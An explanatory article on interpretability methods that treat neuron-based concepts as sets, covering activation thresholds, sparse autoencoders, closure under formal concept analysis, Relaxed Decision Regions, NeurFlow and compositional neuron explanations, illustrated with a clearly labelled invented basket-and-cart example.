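# Union, intersection and difference of neuron-based concepts in neural network interpretability

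## What it means to treat a neural concept as a set

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network performs its task, but nobody decides what an individual neuron should stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work out what each neuron stands for afterwards. A common method is to collect the inputs a neuron responds to, look for what they share, and give the neuron a name such as "dog" or "legal text".

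If neurons mark out sets of inputs, it might be possible to combine concepts using set operations. The union of two sets contains everything in either, the intersection contains only what is in both, and the difference contains what is in the first but not the second. Union might build "container" out of "basket" and "shopping cart", intersection might narrow "container" down to "basket", and difference might find what separates baskets from carts. How well this works depends on details that the word "concept" often leaves unclear, starting with what the sets contain.

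### Neurons, activations and thresholds

A neuron produces one number for each input, its activation. An input is either in an ordinary set or not, so defining a set from these activations requires a threshold, δ. Neuron n counts as active on input x when its activation n(x) exceeds δ, and as inactive otherwise. The inputs on which the neuron is active form its activating set, {x : n(x) > δ}.

The analyst chooses the threshold, and applying it discards information, because an image that barely passes counts the same as one that activates the neuron most strongly. In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) apply thresholds to the last layer before the output of image classifiers. They give every neuron two yes-or-no attributes, "above δ" and "not above δ", and call the choice of δ a difficult problem that depends on the learning task. The choice also depends on the type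 of neuron. They find it hard to set a sensible cut-off for "not active" in neurons with the common ReLU function, which replaces every negative value with zero.

The same step appears in neuroscience. Endres and Földiák (2008), in *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis*, turned recordings from a monkey's visual cortex into yes-or-no responses, while stressing that they did not believe real neurons to be binary. They then varied the threshold, a probability first set at 0.5. The groupings they had described survived up to 0.7, though some images moved into more general groups. This kind of check is easy to run, and a combined set that vanishes when the threshold shifts a little deserves less trust.

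### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a neuron that is easy to interpret. Its activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and manipulating it pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Describing such a neuron requires no set algebra, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several things people regard as unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, so features share neurons. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the same layer can contain both single-meaning and polysemantic neurons, and the network may reserve the single-meaning ones for its most important or frequent features.

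Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to pull the mixture apart. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a few active units out of many. *ESSI* (2026), a paper on concept search in a vision model, describes it as a shallow network with a middle layer much wider than its input and a penalty that keeps most of that layer silent. The units of the middle layer are called latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the computation as follows, where v is the list of activations from the original network:

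z = W_enc(v − b_pre) + b_enc,  a = Act(z),  v̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. Each latent i receives a score z_i, the function Act turns the scores into activations a_i, and v̂ is the reconstruction of v. In a ReLU SAE, a_i equals z_i when the score is positive and zero otherwise, and training minimises ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations. A Top-K SAE instead keeps only the k largest scores, sets the rest to zero, and then applies ReLU.

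Zero is therefore a natural threshold for a latent, and Zhang and colleagues use it. The activating set of a ReLU latent is then the set of inputs whose activations fall on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The boundary is more complicated in a Top-K SAE, because a latent with a positive score stays inactive if k others score higher. The set operations that follow apply to latents as well as neurons.

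### Activating sets, neuron groups and human labels

Researchers who describe a concept as a set may mean any of three sets. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs because people interpret a latent by studying the examples that activate it most strongly. The interpretation therefore already rests on a set of examples, whatever one believes about concepts in the abstract.

Other work represents a concept by a set of neurons, here called a neuron group. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) takes the most salient neurons for each of several concepts and measures how much these groups overlap using Jaccard similarity, also known as intersection over union (IoU). This is the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union. The overlap was smaller among SAE latents than among the original model's neurons, which suggests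 less polysemanticity, but some latents remained polysemantic. Two concepts whose neuron groups overlap little may still apply to many of the same inputs.

The remaining candidate is the set of inputs that a human label covers, such as all the images an annotator would call "basket". This set is easy to confuse with an activating set because both contain inputs. But membership in the label's set depends on human judgment, while membership in the activating set depends on the network and the threshold, so whether the two sets coincide has to be measured.

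Zhang and colleagues discuss a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to both cats and cars. The neuron is polysemantic when measured against the labels "cat" and "car", but they report Nick Cammarata's argument that it detects one shape that cats and cars share. The two readings are compatible on the set view, because the neuron has a single set of inputs that activate it, and English has no word for that set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly treats human interpretability as a property that some concepts have, not a requirement for being one.

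### An invented example: baskets and carts

The following data are invented, and small enough to check by hand. Suppose we study four neurons in a network and give it eleven images: four baskets, four shopping carts, a bicycle, an empty shop aisle and a bucket. A cross marks each image on which a neuron is active. The phrase under each neuron's name is a person's guess at what that neuron detects.

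| Images | n1 (filled container) | n2 (shop shelves) | n3 (carrying handle) | n4 (wheels) |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| b1, b2, b3 (baskets) | × | × | × | |
| b4 (basket) | × | | × | |
| c1, c2, c3, c4 (shopping carts) | × | × | | × |
| o1 (bicycle) | | | | × |
| o2 (empty shop aisle) | | × | | |
| o3 (bucket) | | | × | |

No single neuron is active on exactly the four baskets. The closest is n3, which is active on all four and on the bucket, so its Jaccard similarity with the label "basket" is 4/5, or 0.8. Researchers also use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected images that carry the label) and recall (the share of labelled images that the neuron selects). Here precision is 0.8 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.89.

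Two neurons can select a concept more precisely than one, provided we specify how to read them together. Under the all-of reading, a neuron group is active only when every member is active. The group {n1} selects all eight images of baskets and carts, while {n1, n3} selects only the four baskets. Adding n2 leaves three, because b4 was photographed away from the shelves. Adding neurons to the group therefore narrows the concept.

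Under the any-of reading, a group is active when at least one member is, so adding a neuron can enlarge the set of selected images but never shrink it. {n1, n3} now selects nine images, the baskets and carts plus the bucket. Both readings occur in research on SAEs, so a list of neurons defines a concept only when the reading is specified. Zhang and colleagues build their multi-neuron concepts on the all-of reading. They need the any-of reading, a union of activating sets, to describe feature splitting, in which several narrow latents of a large SAE replace one broad latent of a smaller SAE.

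### Two maps between inputs and neurons

Two maps define the all-of reading precisely. For any set A of inputs, f(A) is the set of neurons active on every input in A. For any group M of neurons, g(M) is the set of inputs that activate every neuron in M. In the example, f of the four baskets is {n1, n3}, and f of the four carts is {n1, n2, n4}. The set g({n1, n4}) is the four carts, and g of the empty group is all eleven images, because an empty group contains no neurons that an image must activate. When A contains a single input, f(A) is the set of neurons or latents active on that input. For latents, this set is the input's signature.

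The maps obey one rule, from which most of the algebra follows:

A ⊆ g(M) exactly when M ⊆ f(A).

The proof follows from the table. The left side means that every image in A activates every neuron in M. The right side means that every neuron in M is active on every image in A. In both cases, the table has a cross in every cell where a row in A meets a column in M. Mathematicians call such a pair of maps a Galois connection. It reverses order, because enlarging a set of inputs can only remove neurons from f, and enlarging a group of neurons can only remove inputs from g. For example, the baskets alone share the neurons {n1, n3}, but the baskets and carts together share only {n1}.

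The maps come from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies tables of objects and attributes, and were used on brain cells before Zhang and colleagues' work on latents. Endres and Földiák treated the pictures shown to a monkey as objects and its brain cells as attributes. In one analysis, of 364 pictures and 13 cells, they found a family of sets that contained only faces. The broad sets at the top, with human and cartoon faces in general, had groups of three cells. Towards the bottom, the sets introduced mostly single monkey faces, and the lowest had a group of seven cells. They took this to mean that a monkey's brain represents other monkeys in finer detail than it represents humans or cartoons. The mathematics guarantees that larger groups of cells go with smaller sets of pictures, but which pictures ended up where is an empirical finding. Endres and Földiák left open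 whether brains use these structures.

### Closure

Applying f and then g to a set of inputs A gives its closure, g(f(A)), which is the smallest set containing A that the available neurons can pick out under the all-of reading. The set of baskets is its own closure, because f gives {n1, n3} and g maps that back to b1 to b4. The closure of the bicycle alone includes all four carts, because the only neuron active on the bicycle, n4, is also active on the carts. No neuron is active on both the bicycle and the empty aisle, so the closure of that pair is all eleven images.

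Closure shows how finely the neurons can distinguish sets of images. The eleven images have 2,048 subsets, but the sixteen possible groups of these four neurons select only ten of them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a nonempty group of the existing neurons can represent a human concept exactly only if the concept equals its closure. Whether it does depends on which attributes are allowed. Allowing "not active" as an attribute, as Hirth and Hanika do, adds further sets. For example, "n4 active and n1 inactive" selects only the bicycle.

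It also depends on the sample. Both {n1, n4} and {n2, n4} select the four carts, and f of the carts contains all three neurons, including n2, the neuron for shop shelves. Shelves aren't part of what makes something a shopping cart. n2 is included because all four photographs happen to show a shop, and adding one picture of a cart in a car park would remove it. How researchers choose a group in practice, with noisier data and thousands of neurons, is a separate problem.

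In formal concept analysis, a "formal concept" is a closed set of inputs paired with the neurons active on all of them. Such a set may have no name in any human language. The seven images selected by {n1, n2} (three baskets and all the carts) form a closed set. "Filled containers in front of shelves" describes it well enough, but few annotators would have thought to ask for it.

### What "union" unites

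Order reversal makes a common ambiguity easy to see. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (Clark, Lerchner and colleagues, 2021) describes a concept by a set of features with their values. RED is the set containing "colour: red", and CIRCLE is the set containing "shape: circle". The union of these two sets contains both entries and describes the red circle, a narrower concept than either. Intersection gives a broader concept. BLACK CIRCLE and HEAVY CIRCLE share only "shape: circle", so their intersection is CIRCLE.

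Someone who thinks of concepts as sets of things will expect the reverse. The union of all red things and all circles contains red squares and blue circles, and it is broader than either. There is no contradiction, because the two calculations unite different objects, in one case requirements and in the other case instances. For neurons under the all-of reading, the rules are

g(M ∪ N) = g(M) ∩ g(N) and f(A ∪ B) = f(A) ∩ f(B).

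When two groups of neurons are combined by union, the resulting group selects only the inputs that both original groups select. Similarly, the neurons active on every input in the union of two input sets are those active on every input in both sets. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) uses the same relation for language models. It represents an attribute such as "can fly" as a direction with a threshold, and a concept as the region that meets the thresholds for all its attributes. The union of two concepts' attributes therefore corresponds to the intersection of their regions.

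Difference is just as ambiguous. Clark and colleagues remove BLACK from BLACK CIRCLE and obtain CIRCLE, which is a broader concept. But removing all black things from the set of black circles leaves nothing. An instruction to subtract one concept from another must therefore specify whether to remove features, neurons or inputs.

A description can also lack instances in the world or in a dataset. Clark and colleagues allow PINK ELEPHANT as a concept even though the world contains no examples, because its instances are points in an agent's internal representation. In formal concept analysis, the same description may select an empty set, depending on the objects in the table. The group {n3, n4}, handle and wheels, selects none of the eleven images. This result depends on the images as well as the neurons, because a basket on wheels might well activate both.

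None of these definitions requires the network to have learned anything. If one filled the table with crosses at random, f, g and closure would obey the same rules. Endres and Földiák did something similar when they randomly reassigned their pictures to the recorded responses. The sets were nested exactly as before, but an observer could no longer give them names such as "face" or "round". Zhang and colleagues report that some intersections of language model latents have a clear meaning and others have none, even when the latents are often active together. Union, intersection and difference can be applied to any sets, so the question is when the result describes the network and when it is a product of the threshold, the sample of inputs and the analyst's choice of neurons.

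## Choosing the neurons that stand for a concept

With four baskets and four neurons, it is easy to see which neurons the baskets share. A real network has thousands of neurons, and few of them are active on every example of anything a person would name. An analyst who wants a neuron group for "basket" has to make several choices, usually in this order:

1. Pick inputs that show the concept, and other inputs to compare them with.
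2. Decide how large an activation must be for a neuron to count as active.
3. Select neurons that respond differently to the examples and to the other inputs.
4. Cluster the selected neurons, if they seem to detect more than one thing.
5. Check the group on inputs that played no part in choosing it.

Using a single neuron to stand for a concept is simpler but often not enough. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found in *Net2Vec* that image networks mostly need several filters to encode a concept, and that one filter often helps encode several concepts. A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in an image, and researchers commonly treat each filter as one neuron.

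### Examples and comparison inputs

An analyst who already has a concept in mind can start from labelled inputs, such as all the images that annotators called "basket". Labels make it possible to compute precision and recall for any group, but they are expensive. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024) also point out in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* that a predefined concept may not reflect how the model behaves. They start from a single image and use the network's activations to find others like it. One can also start from one neuron and collect the inputs that activate it most strongly. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) do this in *NeurFlow* and acknowledge as a limitation that it ignores the rest of the neuron's activation range.

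The choice of comparison inputs matters just as much. If we compare the baskets only with the shopping carts, n3 (carrying handle) separates them perfectly, and n1 (filled container) is useless because it is active on all eight images. If we compare the baskets only with the bucket, n1 separates them and n3 is useless.

Chang and colleagues use this to investigate errors. One of their networks classified a French bulldog as a Saluki, a slender hunting dog. They compared the image and its neighbours with images from the French bulldog class, and looked at which parts of the image the selected neurons responded to. They concluded that visible long legs, a typical Saluki feature, had caused the mistake.

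### Turning activations into a yes/no table

Hirth and Hanika build two tables, each with one column per neuron in the last hidden layer. In the first table, each row is an image and each cell holds the neuron's activation. In the second, each row is an output class, such as "plum", and each cell holds the weight of the connection from the neuron to that class. They then use a threshold to replace each column in both tables with two yes-or-no columns, "above" and "not above".

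Images and classes now have rows of the same kind, so one can assign each image to the class with the most similar row. Fidelity is the share of images for which this class matches the network's own output, and it measures how much information remains after the threshold. For VGG16, a network that classifies photographs, fidelity was 0.945 with the original numbers and 0.552 after a threshold at zero. It fell from 0.999 to 0.000 for ResNet152V2, but only from 0.985 to 0.957 for EfficientNet-B7.

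Hirth and Hanika attribute the poor results of VGG16 and ResNet152V2 to the difficulty of defining "not active" for ReLU neurons, which both networks use. This cannot be the whole explanation, because smaller ReLU networks that they trained on photographs of fruit kept a fidelity of 0.80 to 0.90. Networks with the Tanh function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, did best. With a threshold of zero, which split their activations almost exactly in half, they kept a fidelity of 0.94 to 0.98. Hirth and Hanika also tried means, medians and other thresholds derived from the data, but zero gave better fidelity.

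An analyst can rarely change a finished network's activation function, but can check how often each neuron exceeds the threshold. A neuron that exceeds it on nearly every input, or on almost none, does little to distinguish concepts, but a different threshold might make it useful.

Thresholding can also merge concepts before any set operation begins. In one fruit network, "Cherry 1" and "Plum" had identical rows, and in another, "Apple Red 1" and "Apple Pink Lady" did. No union, intersection or difference of the columns can separate the two classes in either pair, although both networks classified about 98% of images correctly.

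In return, the analyst can apply simple rules to the yes/no table. A decision tree, which classifies by applying a sequence of simple tests, had an accuracy of 0.017 on the original numbers from a VGG16 fruit network and 0.972 on the yes/no table.

The "not above" columns increase the number of closed sets. For a ResNet50 fruit network with 16 neurons in the last layer, Hirth and Hanika counted 5,872 closed sets without these columns and 133,130 with them. With 32 neurons, the count rose from 165,009 to 3,803,799. The extra sets give an analyst more ways to describe a concept exactly, but they also increase the risk of fitting chance patterns in the sample.

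### How consistently a neuron must respond

After fixing the activation threshold, the analyst must choose how many examples a neuron has to be active on to stand for the concept. The strictest rule, the map f, selects only the neurons that are active on every example, which gives {n1, n3} for the baskets.

Suppose we relax the rule to accept any neuron that is active on at least 70% of the baskets. Then n2, the neuron for shop shelves, joins the group because it is active on three of the four. The all-of group {n1, n2, n3} matches only those three baskets, so precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.86. The more lenient rule for neurons makes the all-of concept narrower, whereas it would expand the any-of concept from nine images to ten.

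The result of this rule also depends on the activation threshold δ. Suppose n3's activations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the first three baskets, 0.4 on b4, whose handle is partly hidden, and 0.5 on the bucket. A threshold of 0.3 reproduces the original table. Raising n3's threshold to 0.45 removes b4 from the neuron's activating set but keeps the bucket.

| δ for n3 | Share of baskets required | Neurons selected | Images found (all-of) | F1 |
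|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | n1, n3 | 4 baskets | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 70% | n1, n2, n3 | 3 baskets | 0.86 |
| 0.45 | 100% | n1 | 4 baskets, 4 carts | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 70% | n1, n2, n3 | 3 baskets | 0.86 |

At the higher threshold, the strict rule excludes n3 because of a single basket, and the one neuron left is not enough to distinguish baskets from carts. The 70% rule gives the same result as before. Requiring a neuron to pass the threshold on every example works well for a few clean images, but it may leave no neurons when there are hundreds of varied photographs, so some tolerance is usually necessary. However, tolerance makes it more likely that neurons for the typical surroundings, such as shelves, are included.

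### Relaxed Decision Regions

Chang and colleagues' method requires a target image but no labels. It gives each neuron the state 1 if its ReLU output is above zero and 0 otherwise, so each image becomes a string of ones and zeros. It then measures the distance between two images as the number of neurons whose states differ, called the Hamming distance.

In one test the target was a photograph of a stage. The nearest images by Hamming distance showed people in stage-like places. When Chang and colleagues used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of activations, the four nearest images included a prayer rug. By Hamming distance, 375 other images were closer to the target than the rug was. But even the nearest neighbours differed from the target on more than 2,700 neurons, so requiring a match on every neuron would have excluded all of them. The method therefore looks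 for a small number of neurons on which similar images agree:

1. Take the k images nearest to the target, including the target itself, as the examples. The rest of the training images form the comparison set.
2. Keep only the neurons that have the same state on all k examples.
3. For each of these neurons, compute the gap |p − q|, where p is the share of examples on which it is active and q is the share of comparison images on which it is active.
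4. Select the t neurons with the largest gaps.
5. Collect every image that has the same states as the examples on all t neurons.

The images collected in the last step lie in the same area of activation space, called a Relaxed Decision Region. Some selected neurons may be inactive on every example, so the requirements may include one such as "no wheels". In the notation used earlier, step 2 computes f of the examples in a table that also has "not active" columns, and step 5 applies g to t of the resulting attributes. Using all the attributes would give the closure of the examples. Using only some removes requirements, so the result contains the closure and may be larger, which explains the word "relaxed".

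The basket table shows how this works. Let the target be b1 and k be 4. The nearest images are the other three baskets, since b2 and b3 have the same string as b1 and b4 differs on one neuron, while every other image differs on at least two. The neuron n2 drops out because it is active on only three of the baskets. The gaps for the others are

n3: |1 − 1/7| ≈ 0.86,  n4: |0 − 5/7| ≈ 0.71,  n1: |1 − 4/7| ≈ 0.43.

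With t = 1, the group requires n3 to be active and selects the baskets and the bucket. With t = 2, it also requires n4 to be inactive, but the selection stays the same because the bucket, like the baskets, has no wheels. With t = 3, the group adds n1, which excludes the bucket. The pair {n1, n3} would select the same four baskets with one fewer neuron.

Chang and colleagues prove that picking neurons one at a time is optimal for their objective, but this objective adds up a separate score for each neuron. A neuron's score doesn't depend on whether it removes false positives that the other neurons leave, so the method can select several neurons that make the same distinction.

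A larger t gives a more specific concept because each neuron adds a requirement. A larger k tends to give a more general one, because more neighbours bring in more varied examples, which agree on fewer neurons. Chang and colleagues found that k between 5 and 10 and t between 9 and 15 worked well in the later convolutional layers they tested. The example in their published code, *Relaxed-Decision-Region*, uses k = 8 and t = 10. With the same settings, one region in VGG19 contained images of several dog breeds and of gymnasts' parallel bars, which they interpret as the concept "legs".

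The coherence test used networks that had learned only to distinguish cats from dogs and checked whether the regions also picked out individual breeds. It measured purity, the share of images in a region that show the same breed as the target image, for regions built around 50 random targets. The alternatives in the table below used groups of the same size. A concept activation vector is a direction in activation space that separates the examples from other images.

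| Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relaxed Decision Region | 0.351 | 0.408 | 0.346 |
| Nearest images, Hamming distance | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| Nearest images, ordinary (Euclidean) distance | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.275 |
| Concept activation vector | 0.314 | 0.387 | 0.323 |

The dataset has 37 breeds, so a random group would have a purity of about 0.03. The regions clearly contain information about breed that nobody gave the networks, although most images in a typical region still show a different breed from the target. The table also shows that replacing Euclidean distance with Hamming distance raises purity more than selecting neurons does in all three networks. On VGG19, for example, changing the distance adds 0.12 and selecting neurons adds about 0.05.

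Chang and colleagues also measured entropy, which is lower when a group contains fewer breeds or one breed dominates. The regions had the lowest entropy on VGG19 and ResNet50, but on MobileNetV2 the plain nearest neighbours had slightly lower entropy (1.498) than the regions (1.531).

### NeurFlow: splitting neurons before grouping them

Relaxed Decision Regions treat each neuron as a single yes-or-no attribute. This is awkward for a polysemantic neuron, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, because "active" might mean either. NeurFlow, the method of Cao and colleagues, sorts the images that activate a neuron before grouping the neuron with others.

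Cao and colleagues start with a target neuron, which is at first the output neuron for a class such as "bee". They cut the images of that class into patches of different sizes and define the neuron's concept as the 50 patches that activate it most, using this ranking instead of the activation threshold. They then look for the neurons in the previous layer that matter most to this concept, meaning those that most change the target neuron's top patches when switched off. Let V be the target neuron's top patches, and let V_S be its top patches when a set S of neurons in the previous layer is switched off. The "core concept neurons" are the set S of at most τ neurons that minimizes the overlap |V ∩ V_S|.

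Trying every set is impossible, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has more than 10³⁴ groups of sixteen. Cao and colleagues score each earlier neuron with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much one quantity contributes to another by adding up small changes. They then keep the τ neurons whose scores have the largest absolute values. On average, these groups changed the target's top patches more than random groups of the same size did, and only a few random groups changed them more.

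The next step splits each core neuron's top patches into "semantic groups". Cao and colleagues describe each patch by its average activation on each filter in a layer, then cluster patches with similar descriptions. Ideally, the cat and car neuron would have one cluster of cats and one of cars. They then cluster the semantic groups of different neurons in the same way. Two neurons belong to the same neuron group if they have semantic groups in the same cluster, so the cat and car neuron can join one neuron group through its cat patches and another through its car patches.

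NeurFlow uses both readings of a neuron group. Cao and colleagues define a group's concept as the union of its semantic groups, which resembles the any-of reading. To detect the concept in a new image, they divide each neuron's activation by its maximum and take the geometric mean. This resembles the all-of reading, because the mean is low if any one activation is close to zero. If five neurons score 0.9 and a sixth scores 0.001, the geometric mean is only about 0.29. Cao and colleagues recognise this problem and compute the score from only the five neurons nearest the group's centre.

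### What happens when the neurons are switched off

Cao and colleagues tested the core neurons of 50 randomly chosen classes in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. They switched off either the core neurons or all the other neurons in the layer, and compared the results with those for random sets of equal size. At layer 5a of GoogLeNet, switching off the core neurons reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while switching off random neurons had little effect. When they kept only the core neurons, the networks performed much better than with the same number of random neurons.

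These results show that the core neurons matter for recognising the class, but random neurons are a weak comparison for neurons chosen by their influence. NeuronMCT, an earlier method designed to find neurons critical to the network's output directly, selects many of the same neurons, with an overlap (F1) of 0.72 in ResNet50 and 0.79 in GoogLeNet. The experiment also tests all the core neurons of a class at once, so it cannot show that a particular group of them stands for a particular concept.

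A smaller experiment by Cao and colleagues comes closer to that question. They studied images that ResNet50 had wrongly classified as bees and found groups of neurons that they interpreted as pink petals, green background and bee. Switching off the petal or background group changed the prediction to something other than "bee", while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. When they switched off a group, the images whose bee score fell most also contained the feature they had assigned to that group. This is better evidence for the labels, though it covers only a few groups in one class.

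### How many neurons to keep

In NeurFlow, the limit τ determines how many neurons are selected. When Cao and colleagues kept only the core neurons and switched off the rest, accuracy was unstable with τ = 4 or 8 but barely changed between τ = 20 and τ = 24. Adding 50% more neurons to a selection made with τ = 16 had almost no effect in ResNet50 and helped at only one layer in GoogLeNet. The number of top patches mattered less. With between 30 and 190 patches, on average at least fourteen of the sixteen selected neurons were the same as with 50 patches.

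Other purposes require much larger selections. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, use the selection step of Relaxed Decision Regions in a network that predicts rain from radar images. They select neurons for each of several causes of rainfall, such as a stationary front. For a new case, they take the union of the neurons selected for its most probable causes and search for similar past cases using only those neurons. Using 300 activations instead of about 1.66 million reduced the search time from 6.8 seconds to 1.5 and precision among the three nearest cases from 0.471 to 0.467.

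Chang and colleagues recommend at most 15 neurons and Kim and colleagues use 300, but the two methods use neurons differently. In a Relaxed Decision Region, a case must match on every neuron, so using 300 would probably exclude nearly everything except the examples. Kim and colleagues use the neurons to measure distance, so a mismatch on one makes a case slightly less similar without excluding it. Their union of neuron lists fits neither the all-of nor the any-of reading.

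### Checking the group on new inputs

A group of neurons will usually seem to represent the concept well on the inputs used to choose it. A Relaxed Decision Region always contains all the examples used to build it, because step 2 discards every neuron on which they differ.

Suppose we photograph four full baskets in kitchens, and n1 and n3 are active on all of them while n2 is inactive. The group {n1, n3} detects all four. The group {n1, n2, n3}, which had an F1 of 0.86 on the original images, detects none, because it also requires n2, which responds to shelves. Both groups might miss an empty basket, since n1 seems to detect filled containers.

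New comparison images are just as important. The bucket in the original table did not activate n1, presumably because it was empty. A full bucket with a handle might activate both n1 and n3, so the group that had selected the baskets perfectly would have a false positive. An analyst who changes the thresholds or the neurons in response needs another set of new images, because they have now used these to choose the group.

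## Describing one neuron with AND, OR and NOT

A neuron group uses several neurons to stand for one concept. Conversely, several human concepts can describe one neuron. The set operations then apply to the sets of human labels, where OR is union (as in "water OR river"), AND is intersection, and AND NOT is difference. The aim is to find the formula whose set most closely matches the neuron's activating set.

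### Network Dissection

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first widely used method of this kind. It labels each neuron in an image network with a single concept and allows no formulas. It requires a probing dataset, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. A neuron in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each image, and the method enlarges this grid until every pixel has a value. It then sets each neuron's threshold so that 0.5% of all pixels have values above it. These pixels form the activating set, which here contains parts of images instead of whole images. The method labels the neuron with the concept whose pixels have the highest IoU with this set.

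A single label can be misleading. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a neuron that Network Dissection labels "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten labels, which joins pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places with OR and excludes football fields and railings, raises the IoU to 0.17. The neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the best match among the single labels.

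### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas find such formulas with a beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates:

1. Score every label by its IoU with the neuron's activating set and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of these with every other label, using AND, OR and NOT.
3. Score the new formulas, keep the ten best, and repeat up to a maximum length.

For one neuron in their illustration, "water" has an IoU of 0.14 and "river" has 0.08. "Water OR river" reaches 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" reaches 0.16.

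Because the search discards most candidates early, it can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that always finds it. For each partial formula, this search calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. It drops a formula only when its highest possible IoU is below one that another formula is sure to reach. With formulas of up to three labels, beam search returned a formula other than the optimal one for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The gains in IoU were small, with the average rising from 0.073 to 0.077 among the ResNet neurons whose formulas differed.

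Some of the differences changed a formula's meaning but not its IoU. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. But the dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room, so that exception is untested. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms. Two formulas can therefore select the same pixels in a sample and still make different predictions about new images.

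### What the formulas found

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that recognises scenes such as kitchens and streets. Their dataset had 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels, and longer formulas added little.

They then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 (69%) detected a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic. Of the 88, 50 had formulas of related words, such as "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower", and ten had formulas that narrowed a concept with AND NOT. The remaining 28 had formulas of apparently unrelated words, but Mu and Andreas could see a visual pattern shared by the images.

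Even the best available formula can describe a neuron only loosely. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, calculated more detailed scores for three-label formulas in the same type of network. On average, a formula covered 15% of the pixels where the neuron was active, and the neuron was active on 18% of the pixels the formula covered.

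Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sets here contain pairs of sentences, and the labels mark the words and parts of speech in each. Many neurons matched crude rules. One responded when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second. Others responded when the second sentence contained a verb such as "sleeping", which often appears in contradictory pairs in the training data.

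The image network tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated neurons whose formulas had a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31), but the language network tended to be less accurate on such inputs (−0.60). A high IoU therefore doesn't show that a neuron is useful. A simple rule about words can describe a neuron accurately because the network relies on a shortcut.

### Using a formula to predict mistakes

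If a formula describes a neuron correctly, it should help someone predict what the network will do with an altered input. Mu and Andreas tested this by editing images and sentences, and called the results "copy-paste" examples. One of the neurons that contribute most to the class "swimming hole" has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When they made the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, ResNet-18 changed its prediction to "grotto", and so did several other networks trained on the same scenes. A neuron that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed ResNet-18's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though not all the other networks made this mistake.

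In the language network, one neuron responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and contributes to the answer "contradiction". In one pair, the first sentence described three women preparing a meal, and Mu and Andreas changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The new sentence doesn't contradict the first, but the network classified the pair as a contradiction.

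These predictions are a stricter test of a formula than a good fit, because they require using it to come up with an input that the search had never seen. But editing an image changes many neurons at once, so researchers cannot attribute the mistake to one neuron without switching that neuron off. Mu and Andreas also selected and made their examples by hand, and they warn against treating the formulas as proof of cause and effect.

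### Why "OR B" can raise the score

A common objection is that a longer formula will fit better whatever the neuron does. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, and "water" covers 1,500 pixels, of which 400 are active. Then

IoU(water) = 400 / (1,000 + 1,500 − 400) = 400 / 2,100 ≈ 0.190.

Now suppose that one photograph shows a piano. The label "piano" covers 30 pixels, none of them water, and the neuron happens to be active on nine. Adding the piano puts nine more pixels in the intersection and 21 more in the union:

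IoU(water OR piano) = 409 / 2,121 ≈ 0.193.

The score has risen, although nine stray pixels are no reason to think that the neuron detects pianos. In general, let I and U be the sizes of the intersection and union before adding B. If B adds h active pixels and m inactive ones, the score becomes (I + h)/(U + m), which is higher than before whenever h/m > I/U. A formula with a lower score is therefore easier to improve. Mu and Andreas found an average IoU of 0.059 for single labels. At that level, a new label raises the score if it adds more than one active pixel for every 17 inactive ones.

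A label unrelated to the neuron would usually fail even this test, since only one pixel in 200 is active. But the search tries more than a thousand labels at each step and chooses the best, and small labels can pass by luck.

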